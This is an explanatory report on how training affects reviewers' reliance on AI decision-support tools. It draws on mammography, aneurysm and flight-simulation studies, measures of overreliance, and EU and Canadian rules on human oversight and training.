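# Training reviewers to use AI decision-support tools: what it changes and what it does not prevent

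## Why are reviewers trained, and what is the training meant to prevent?

An AI decision-support tool gives a score, label or recommendation on a case and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use these tools to analyse scans, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and welfare offices to select claims for further checks. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and makes or approves the decision, such as a doctor, judge, caseworker or control-room operator. Some of reviewers' training covers how to operate the software. The rest, called interpretive training, covers what the output means, where the tool fails and how much to rely on it. Its aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

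A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, assigns it a category on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The category expresses how suspicious the image looks and largely determines whether the patient next has routine screening, an early repeat scan or a biopsy. When an AI system has already displayed a suggested category beside the image, the patient depends on the radiologist to notice if it is wrong, and she has to do so with the suggestion in view.

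### The mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), put 27 radiologists in this position. Each radiologist assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with a suggested category in view for each one. The researchers said the suggestions came from an AI system, but they had simulated the AI and knew in advance which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to build the system's credibility, as Sánchez explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

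| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three of the twelve mammograms correctly on average, and the very experienced between five and six. The inexperienced were also more easily swayed by suggestions that rated a mammogram as more worrying than it was. For these suggestions, they scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

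These figures compare mammograms where the tool's suggestion was right with mammograms where it was wrong, not reading with the tool with reading without it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. The researchers also chose the error rate of 12 in 40, which does not describe any actual product. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as signals that call for further testing, and concludes that the research so far does not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. Still, the gap was 60 percentage points for the inexperienced radiologists and 37 for the very experienced, and the wrong suggestions very likely caused some of it.

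The experiment compared more and less experienced radiologists, but it did not test training. A radiologist who has read mammograms for decades has a firmer opinion of her own to weigh against the tool's suggestion. A course on the tool gives her reasons to doubt the suggestion, but it does not make her better at reading the image.

### Automation bias and the errors it leads to

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. A familiar example is a driver who follows satellite navigation and stops reading the road signs.

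A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the driver follows the device's directions into a street past a sign that marks it as closed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a medical example. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marking. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. In the mammography experiment, however, very experienced readers also did much worse with wrong suggestions. Because the aneurysm study had only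 nine readers, it is weak evidence that seniority makes anyone immune to such errors.

An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a driver speeds past a school because the device that usually beeps when the speed limit drops stayed silent. Omission errors may be harder to guard against because there is no recommendation on the screen to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated less often and for a shorter time.

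Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking a tool's output less than the task requires. A driver who used to look over the whole suggested route before setting out, but stopped after a year of good routes, has become complacent, even if he has made no mistakes as a result. Complacency causes no errors while the tool is right, so counting errors may not reveal it until the tool fails.

The last two terms describe trusting the tool too much and trusting it too little. Overreliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and commission errors are its plainest form. A driver overrelies when he follows the device into a traffic jam he has just heard about on the radio. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when the driver ignores a warning about a real jam because last week's warning was false. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*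 (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, treats the two as opposite risks and calls underreliance algorithmic aversion.

Underreliance matters because the tools can be good. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. A course that left radiologists suspicious of everything on the screen would reduce their commission errors and could throw away much of this gain. So it is not enough to show that reviewers follow the tool less after training. They have to follow it less when it is wrong, and about as much as before when it is right. (How researchers put numbers on this is the subject of the next section.)

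### Where training could act

A reviewer can go wrong at several points between receiving a wrong suggestion and making a wrong decision. She may not know that the tool has a weakness, or she may know but not think of it when she is busy. She may think of it but be unable to tell that this case is one of the doubtful ones. She may also have looked at the image too briefly to form her own view, or have formed the right view and then given it up.

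*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) documents the last possibility. In this simulation, radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, assigned BI-RADS categories and then chose how to manage the patient, while seeing an AI risk estimate that was sometimes wrong. In cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents had found the true category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in 4.3% of evaluations. More teaching about image features would not have helped the residents who found the true category but followed the AI, and it is an open question whether more teaching about the tool would have.

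Organisations use several forms of training, and each is aimed at a different step.

Onboarding, the training reviewers receive before they first use the tool in real work, is usually a lecture or online module. It covers what data the developers used, how often the tool errs, and which kinds of case it handles badly. For the radiologist, this might be a half-hour course with a few examples of cancers that the system missed.

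Reviewers practise with the tool by working through cases with its suggestions in view, ideally learning the right answer after each one. This is meant to teach them when the tool can be trusted, but how well it does so depends largely on which cases are chosen. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten mammograms were formally a training set, but the system made no errors on them, so the radiologists practised only with correct suggestions. An organisation that demonstrates its new tool on easy cases may unintentionally give reviewers the same experience.

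Refreshers repeat the training at intervals, often yearly, on the assumption that people forget or grow complacent. Separate evidence is needed to show whether refreshers preserve what the first training achieved.

Reminders are short messages about the tool's limits that appear during work, such as a line under the suggested category warning that the system can be wrong. A rotating reminder changes its wording or look so that reviewers keep noticing it. Reminders apply equally to every case, so they don't help a radiologist decide which mammograms to check again. A case-specific cue does this by showing how doubtful the output is for that case, for instance with a low probability next to the suggestion. Cues are part of the tool's design more than of training, though reviewers may need training to interpret them.

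According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests reducing automation bias by showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. These suggestions are all plausible, but his experiment didn't test any of them.

That gap between a plausible remedy and a tested one recurs throughout the research on training, where people often conflate different findings. A study may find that trained reviewers make fewer errors than untrained ones but still make many. In many studies, however, everyone gets the training and researchers then count errors. Such a study can show that training failed to prevent the errors, but not that it was useless, because nobody knows how many errors the same people would have made without it.

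### What the European Union requires

Legislators have adopted training as a safeguard without waiting for this evidence. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. For the mammography tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

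Article 4 deals with "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems at every level of risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, quotes the original wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It also says that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy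 of any individual".

According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and it added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. In exchange for the looser duty, the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The change is easy to overstate, because the old article named a "sufficient" level as the result but never defined it, and the phrase "to their best extent" already left plenty of room. Still, the new article requires an organisation only to make an effort, not to show what any particular reviewer learned.

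Two further articles concern only high-risk systems, and they come closer to the radiologist's problem. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) addresses automation bias by name. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The duty concerning automation bias is to enable awareness, and the wording does not distinguish between a radiologist who is aware of the bias but could still follow a wrong suggestion and one who would not.

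Article 14 has a stronger rule for tools that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately verified it. Unlike the other rules, which govern what reviewers know, this one governs the decision procedure. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

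Article 26 obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (official wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Including authority and support makes sense, given the residents who saw the right answer and deferred anyway. The article does not specify what training is necessary.

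The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing their wording. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on welfare benefits and some tools for police and courts. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only one of the three articles that applies.

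Even after that, regulators will have trouble telling whether a deployer has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standards exist for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise automation bias. The Commission's due guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 may fill some of the gap.

### Canada's graded approach

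Canada's federal government ties training requirements to the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that assist or replace officials in administrative decisions about the people and businesses they serve. Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score places the project at one of four levels, which determines the safeguards. The table gives the requirements from the April 2023 version of the directive, which was revised in June 2025.

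| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Final decision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | May be automatic | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term | May be automatic | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| III | High, hard to reverse | By a person | Documentation and completed training courses |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | By a person | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion |

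Courses become compulsory at the level where a person has to make the final decision, which is where automation bias can do damage. Recurring courses are required only at Level IV. The requirement is more concrete than anything in the European articles, since a department either has proof that its staff completed the course or does not. But the department can prove only completion, and an official could finish the course every year and still approve every recommendation.

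The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of amendments proposed that November, went a little further. Every employee who uses such a system or makes decisions with it would receive training in how to use, oversee, explain or maintain it. Departments would also have to document the cases in which a person overrode the system, and use them to find and correct problems. These records would at least show how often officials departed from the tool, but not whether they were right to, and they would not identify the wrong recommendations that officials accepted.

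The European and Canadian provisions require training, competence or awareness, but none requires a measured change in reviewers' decisions. A hospital could show that it trained all its radiologists by keeping the attendance list from a course. To learn whether the course helped them catch more of the tool's mistakes, it would have to insert suggestions it knew were wrong into their work before and after the course, and compare how many they caught.

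## How is a reviewer's reliance on a tool measured?

To find out how far its radiologists rely on a tool, a hospital has to know three things about each case: what the tool suggested, what the radiologist decided, and what the right answer was. Some studies also record what she thought before she saw the suggestion. Researchers work out actual reliance, the tool's influence on decisions, from these records of behaviour, because what reviewers say about their trust is a poor guide to it. The five common measures are:

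| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the tool's output ÷ all cases |
| Switch rate | Changes from disagreeing to agreeing with the tool ÷ all initial disagreements |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs |
| Acceptance of right advice | Right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs |
| Weight of advice, for numerical judgements | (Final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) |

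### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, since nobody needs to know the right answers, but it is also the least informative. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a reviewer who accepts seven of its outputs, for an agreement rate of 70%. All ten of her decisions are correct if she accepts the seven right outputs, but only four are correct if she accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

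Reviewers' agreement with a tool also includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues compared several medical experiments in which participants made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Radiologists reading knee scans and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays ended up agreeing with the AI at nearly the same rate, in 71% and 72% of cases. But the AI had influenced the orthopaedists much more. They had changed to its answer after 19% of its recommendations, compared with 3% for the radiologists. The X-ray experiment had just seven participants and 12 images, so its figures are rough.

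The switch rate deals with this problem by counting only cases where the reviewer at first disagreed with the tool. It doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, so researchers need to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did so for ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched about 20% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but mostly they kept their first answer.

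That looks very different from the mammography experiment, where radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions. The tasks and participants differed, but the procedure may matter too. The radiologists saw the suggestion from the start, whereas a person who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this concern about studies that ask for an initial decision, and point out that much real work has no such step. In one image-classification experiment they reanalysed, people agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first. So asking for an initial decision in order to measure switching may itself reduce reliance.

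### Accepting wrong and right advice

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Neither measure requires reviewers to make an initial decision before seeing the tool's output, so researchers can calculate both when the output is on the screen from the start.

Researchers disagree, however, about which cases to count. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance as following incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person was right at first and then changed to the wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer accepts 14 of 20 wrong outputs, but would have made the same mistake on her own in five of those cases. On the broad definition, her overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The strict definition considers only the 15 cases she got right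 at first, and she changed to the wrong answer in nine of them, or 60%. The strict figure is the better estimate of the harm the tool did, because the broad one also includes errors the reviewer would have made without it, which training on the tool is unlikely to prevent.

### Weight of advice

When a tool gives a number, a reviewer can accept part of its advice. Say a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, the tool predicts 20, and she revises her estimate to 16. The weight of advice is the fraction of the way she moved towards the tool's number, which here is (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it in full, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. If the tool's number is the same as her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to leave the case out.

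Campagner and colleagues give a version of the formula that ignores plus and minus signs. A doctor who reacted to the prediction of 20 days by *lowering* her estimate from 10 to 4 would also score 0.6 on that version, so the signed formula is safer.

Neither version shows whether the doctor was right to revise her estimate. The revision cut her error from eight days to two if the patient goes home after 18 days, but raised it from one day to five if he goes home after 11. A course that lowers the average weight of advice may therefore have done good or harm. To find out which, researchers have to compare the weights for accurate and inaccurate advice.

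### Why less overreliance can mean worse decisions

The table compares two imaginary training courses on a yes-or-no task with 100 cases, of which the tool gets 80 right. A reviewer decides correctly when she accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 14 | 70% | 82 |
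| After a course that makes reviewers generally suspicious | 66 | 10 | 50% | 76 |
| After a course that teaches them to tell the cases apart | 76 | 10 | 50% | 86 |

Both courses cut overreliance from 70% to 50%, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only that measure. But the suspicious reviewers avoid four mistakes and make ten new ones, because they now reject ten more correct outputs. They also do worse than the tool alone, which gets 80 cases right. The reviewers who learned to tell correct outputs from wrong ones avoid the same four mistakes without making new ones.

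The course that makes reviewers more suspicious causes more mistakes than it prevents here, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. Reviewers reject ten more right outputs and accept four fewer wrong ones, so the course is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true in cancer screening, when the wrong output is an all-clear. But the course that teaches reviewers to tell right outputs from wrong ones is better however the two harms compare.

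Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes the "reliance slope", which is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, and treats a higher slope as a sign of better-judged reliance. The slope can't replace a count of correct decisions, because it gives right and wrong outputs equal weight, however rare the wrong ones are. In the example, it rises from 25 percentage points before training to 45 after the good course, but it also rises to 32.5 after the course that made decisions worse.

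Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, can also separate suspicion from skill. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that the theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. Here the signal is a right output, and saying yes means accepting an output. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(acceptance of right outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 1.12 before training, 0.93 for the suspicious reviewers and 1.64 for those who learned to tell the cases apart. The suspicious reviewers require more evidence before they accept any output, and they have become slightly worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

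Real experiments show similar splits, although the next two tested ways of presenting advice rather than training. *To rely or not to rely?* (2025) describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. The researchers tested three changes to the advice, meant to help people rely on it more sensibly. The changes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

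Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the reverse pattern. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others saw a fuller display, which added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with explanations. Participants with the fuller display made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% of cases against 43.8%). They agreed with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. The difference in rejections could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the fuller display helped people spot errors. Whether the fuller display seems to help therefore depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or by overreliance.

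### What each study design can show

Even with good measures, a study can estimate the effect of training only by comparing decisions reviewers make with and without the training. The most direct way is to choose at random which reviewers are trained, then give both groups the same cases with the same mix of right and wrong outputs. Random assignment matters because reviewers who volunteer for a course on AI errors may already be more careful than their colleagues. If the groups are large enough, a difference in how many right and wrong outputs they accept is probably due to the training.

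A hospital with a dozen radiologists may prefer to test the same people before and after training. This also gives an estimate of the effect, but practice can distort it. By the second test, the radiologists know the task better, have seen more of the tool's mistakes, and may have guessed that someone is planting errors. Separating the effect of training from that of practice requires an untrained group that takes both tests. If overreliance fell from 70% to 50% in the trained group and from 70% to 60% in the untrained group, only half of the improvement would be due to the course. The two tests also need to be equally difficult and use different cases, since the radiologists might remember the answers.

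In a third design, all the reviewers take the course, and the researchers then give some of them correct advice and others wrong advice, as in a trial of physicians trained in AI. This shows how much wrong advice worsens trained reviewers' decisions, but it can't show the effect of the training because everyone received it.

The 100-case example shows how such a result could mislead. After the good course, reviewers decide correctly on 95% of the cases where the tool is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. A researcher who saw only this gap of 45 percentage points might conclude that the course had failed, although the gap was 65 points before the course. After the course that made reviewers suspicious, the gap is 32.5 points, so the harmful course would look better than the good one.

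Every design also needs enough wrong outputs, since overreliance is measured only on those cases. For a single reviewer, a fall from accepting 14 of 20 wrong outputs to accepting 10 could easily be luck. Luck can also affect accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a tool is right on seven of ten cases and a reviewer accepts seven of its outputs at random, she has an 18% chance of making more correct decisions than the tool.

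### What studies measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how appropriately people rely on AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions and 13 measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. Eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate. The review adds another definition of overreliance, which divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. Overreliance figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study states what it counted. The review's appendix also prints the weight-of-advice formula with the numerator and denominator swapped.

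These counts probably make the field look more careful than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the 22 they included, 20 tested laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and most covered a single session. Such experiments can show how people respond to advice when they first use a tool, but not much about how a radiologist responds in her second year with one, when complacency has had time to develop. A wider review by Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, also concludes that the research largely neglects realistic decision-making.

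Lee argues that organisations and researchers often judge whether people are ready to work with an AI system by the model's accuracy, the quality of its explanations or users' reported trust, none of which shows whether a person will catch the tool's mistakes. His paper proposes a set of measures and doesn't systematically count what studies do, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. He recommends testing people's decisions before and after onboarding, and checking later whether the skill has lasted and carries over to new kinds of case.

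Much of the data for this could come from the software's ordinary logs, if they record the reviewer's initial decision, the tool's output and her final decision. The correct answer to each case is harder to get. A missed cancer may be found only months later, and if a welfare office rejects a valid claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, the mistake may never be found. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases when correct answers are slow or expensive to get. To measure overreliance, the sample has to include cases where the reviewer's final decision matched the tool's output, because those include every wrong output she accepted.

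## Does telling people that a tool can be wrong change what they do?

The simplest interpretive training is a short warning, before work begins, that the tool makes mistakes. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested how much the content of such a warning matters. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The tool was a simple monitoring program in a simulated cockpit, not a modern AI system. But the experiment suits the question well, because the researchers knew exactly when the program was wrong and the participants could always find the right answer on their own screens.

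### The flight experiment

Skitka's team divided 144 students into 96 crews, half with one person and half with two. Each crew completed four simulated flights. A student used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took constant attention. The student also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watch a set of gauges. When a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal.

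The decision-support tool, called the Automated Monitoring Aid, displayed a message when one of these events occurred and recommended a response. It was usually right, but six times it displayed nothing when an event needed a response. A crew that also missed the event made an omission error. Another six times the tool gave a wrong directive, for instance by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. A crew that followed the directive made a commission error. Crews could detect the mistake just by looking at the gauge or the map.

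The researchers told every crew that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, that it might miss events or give inappropriate directives, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They then told some crews that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, which was the team's usual instruction in earlier studies. They told the other crews that they *must* check every directive. To some of these crews, they also explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids and that this leads to errors of omission and commission, and they described these errors and ways to prevent them. Half of the crews in the study also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

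| What crews heard about checking | Average commission errors (of 6) | Share of wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, and people over-rely and make two named errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The crews told about over-reliance made about a third fewer commission errors than those told only that they could check, but still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though the same screen showed an accurate gauge or map.

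The gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is about three times its standard error (the amount such a gap typically varies by chance), so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Skitka also reports that crews who heard the explanation did reliably better than those who had only the order, but her averages and spreads support this less well. That gap, 0.72 errors, is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The order to check may also have helped a little. Crews given only the order averaged about half an error fewer than crews who could check if they liked, but with 32 crews in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish this from no effect.

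Even the crews with the mildest instruction knew that the aid could be wrong, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to a plain warning. It doesn't measure the effect of the warning itself, and a group that had heard nothing about errors might have done worse than all three groups. But a plain warning still left many errors, since students who knew that the aid could give inappropriate directives followed nearly two thirds of them.

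Skitka doesn't report how often each group followed *correct* directives. A fall in commission errors can come from general suspicion as well as from better judgement, as the two imaginary courses in the previous section showed. Suspicion would do little harm in this task, because a student who looked at the gauge would see at once whether the directive was right. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category, though, can only look again at the same ambiguous image. She could heed the warning, look again and still choose wrongly, or reject a correct suggestion.

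### Why an explanation might do more than an order

Skitka's team had thought that telling people to verify might be enough to reduce commission errors. Their earlier participants had known only that they could check, and perhaps many had treated checking as optional.

The order may have failed because it is tedious to obey. When the aid is usually right, nearly every check confirms the directive, and each one takes attention away from the joystick. Unlike the order, the explanation gave students a reason to check a tool they had just heard was highly reliable. It also described the mistake closely enough for students to recognise when they were about to make it, for example when a message calls for a button press but the gauge beside it looks normal.

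Students who heard about two kinds of error may also have guessed that the researchers had planted some, and looked out for them. That would be a real change in behaviour, but employers might not be able to reproduce it, because reviewers at work don't usually expect a test. The flights also began straight after the instructions and a five-minute practice session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted a week.

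Another study in Skitka's report helps explain why people follow a bad directive. They might notice the gauge but trust the computer more, or they might never look at the gauge, which Skitka calls a "short-circuited analysis". To distinguish between these explanations, her team asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as the researchers varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

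The students did not favour the computer when it was no more reliable than the gauges, as would be expected if they distrusted gauges in general. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, their average was 0.01. Most chose whichever source was more likely to be right, whether or not an airport was near. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight experiment had probably acted without looking at the gauges, rather than dismissing them. If so, a warning works to the extent that it makes people look at the gauges.

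However, reading about an imagined emergency with every fact laid out is very different from working at a busy screen. Failing to look also can't be the only reason clinicians follow wrong AI advice. The radiology residents who found the true category and then changed the patient's management to follow the AI had looked. A warning that gets people to check would not have been enough for them, because they also needed the confidence to act on what they found.

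Individual students also varied around the average of 0.01. Some leaned towards the computer across the 18 choices and others towards the gauges, and those who scored higher on a test of closed-mindedness leaned slightly more towards the computer. The same warning might therefore correct a reviewer who trusts the tool too much but make one who already trusts it too little trust it even less.

Skitka offers another explanation for the commission errors in the flight experiment. The aid always directed students to act, whereas the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. Some students may have pressed the button because they preferred acting to doing nothing, whichever source recommended it. In the engine scenario, both sources recommended an action and the preference for the computer disappeared, which fits this explanation as well as Skitka's main one. A lecture on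 over-reliance might not reduce a preference for acting.

### The word "Verify"

The on-screen prompt had no detectable effect on either kind of error. It was better timed than the spoken instruction because it appeared when the student had to decide whether to check. But it appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so students could not use it to identify which ones to check. It also could do little to prevent omission errors, because it appeared only with the aid's messages.

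As with the order to check, the experiment is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. It compared 48 crews that saw the prompt with 48 that did not, which is too few to reliably detect a reduction of half an error.

### Why omission errors are harder to reach

On average, crews missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Skitka found that the instructions did not significantly change this number, even though the explanation named omission errors and told students how to avoid them.

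When the aid gives a wrong directive, a student who remembers the warning can check it against the gauge. To catch an event the aid has missed, she has to be looking at the right gauge, without a prompt, during the ten seconds it spends in the red zone. In practice, she has to watch the gauges all the time while also steering, even though the aid was supposed to do the watching for her. In an earlier experiment by Skitka's team, students without an aid missed hardly any such events, so the task itself was manageable. People with the aid seem to have stopped watching the gauges because the aid was doing it for them.

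A few sentences of instruction can change how someone responds to a message, but they don't increase the attention she has to divide between a joystick and a set of gauges. This is probably the main reason for the difference. To catch abnormalities the tool doesn't flag, the radiologist would have to search the whole image as thoroughly as she would without it, and lose some of the time it saves.

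However, the evidence that instruction does not reduce omission errors is weaker than it seems. If the explanation had cut them by a third, as it did commission errors, the groups would have differed by about 0.6 omission errors. Because students varied so much, an experiment of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect that difference. It is safer to conclude that any effect was not large.

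### A second person, and professional pilots

Skitka's team also wanted to know whether a colleague would catch errors that people made despite the warning. People often perform better around others, but they also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

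In the flight experiment, the researchers told both members of a pair that they were responsible for monitoring. One steered and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone.

If two people each independently overlooked 31% of the unannounced events, both would overlook the same event about 10% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size but did not, so the partners were evidently not working as independent checks. They had the same screen and the same aid, and perhaps each assumed that the other was watching. The European rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match differs in requiring each person to reach their own conclusion. Skitka's result is a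 reason to design such a procedure so that the two checks really are separate.

Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for professional pilots in a parallel flight-simulation study at NASA's Ames Research Center. This makes it harder to dismiss the students' errors as the result of inexperience or of having little at stake when taking part for course credit. All the pilots flew in crews of two, so the study can't show whether a second pilot helps.

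### "Cannot be prevented"

Ten years after the flight experiment appeared, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research on how people work with automated systems. It concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Someone deciding whether to pay for a course could easily read this as a finding that training is useless.

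The flight experiment supports the verdict only if "prevented" means "eliminated". Crews given the best instruction still followed 43% of the wrong directives, down from 64%. Conditions were in some ways favourable, since the crews had been warned only minutes earlier and always had an accurate gauge or map in view. At those rates, the instruction would avoid 21 commission errors in every 100 cases where the tool was wrong. An organisation could reasonably give a warning that takes a few minutes and has that effect, but it would still need another way to catch the remaining 43 errors.

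These figures come from one experiment with students, and another task could produce a larger or smaller reduction. They are still relevant to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which relies on awareness to guard against automation bias. The students who heard the explanation had that awareness and were also instructed to check every directive.

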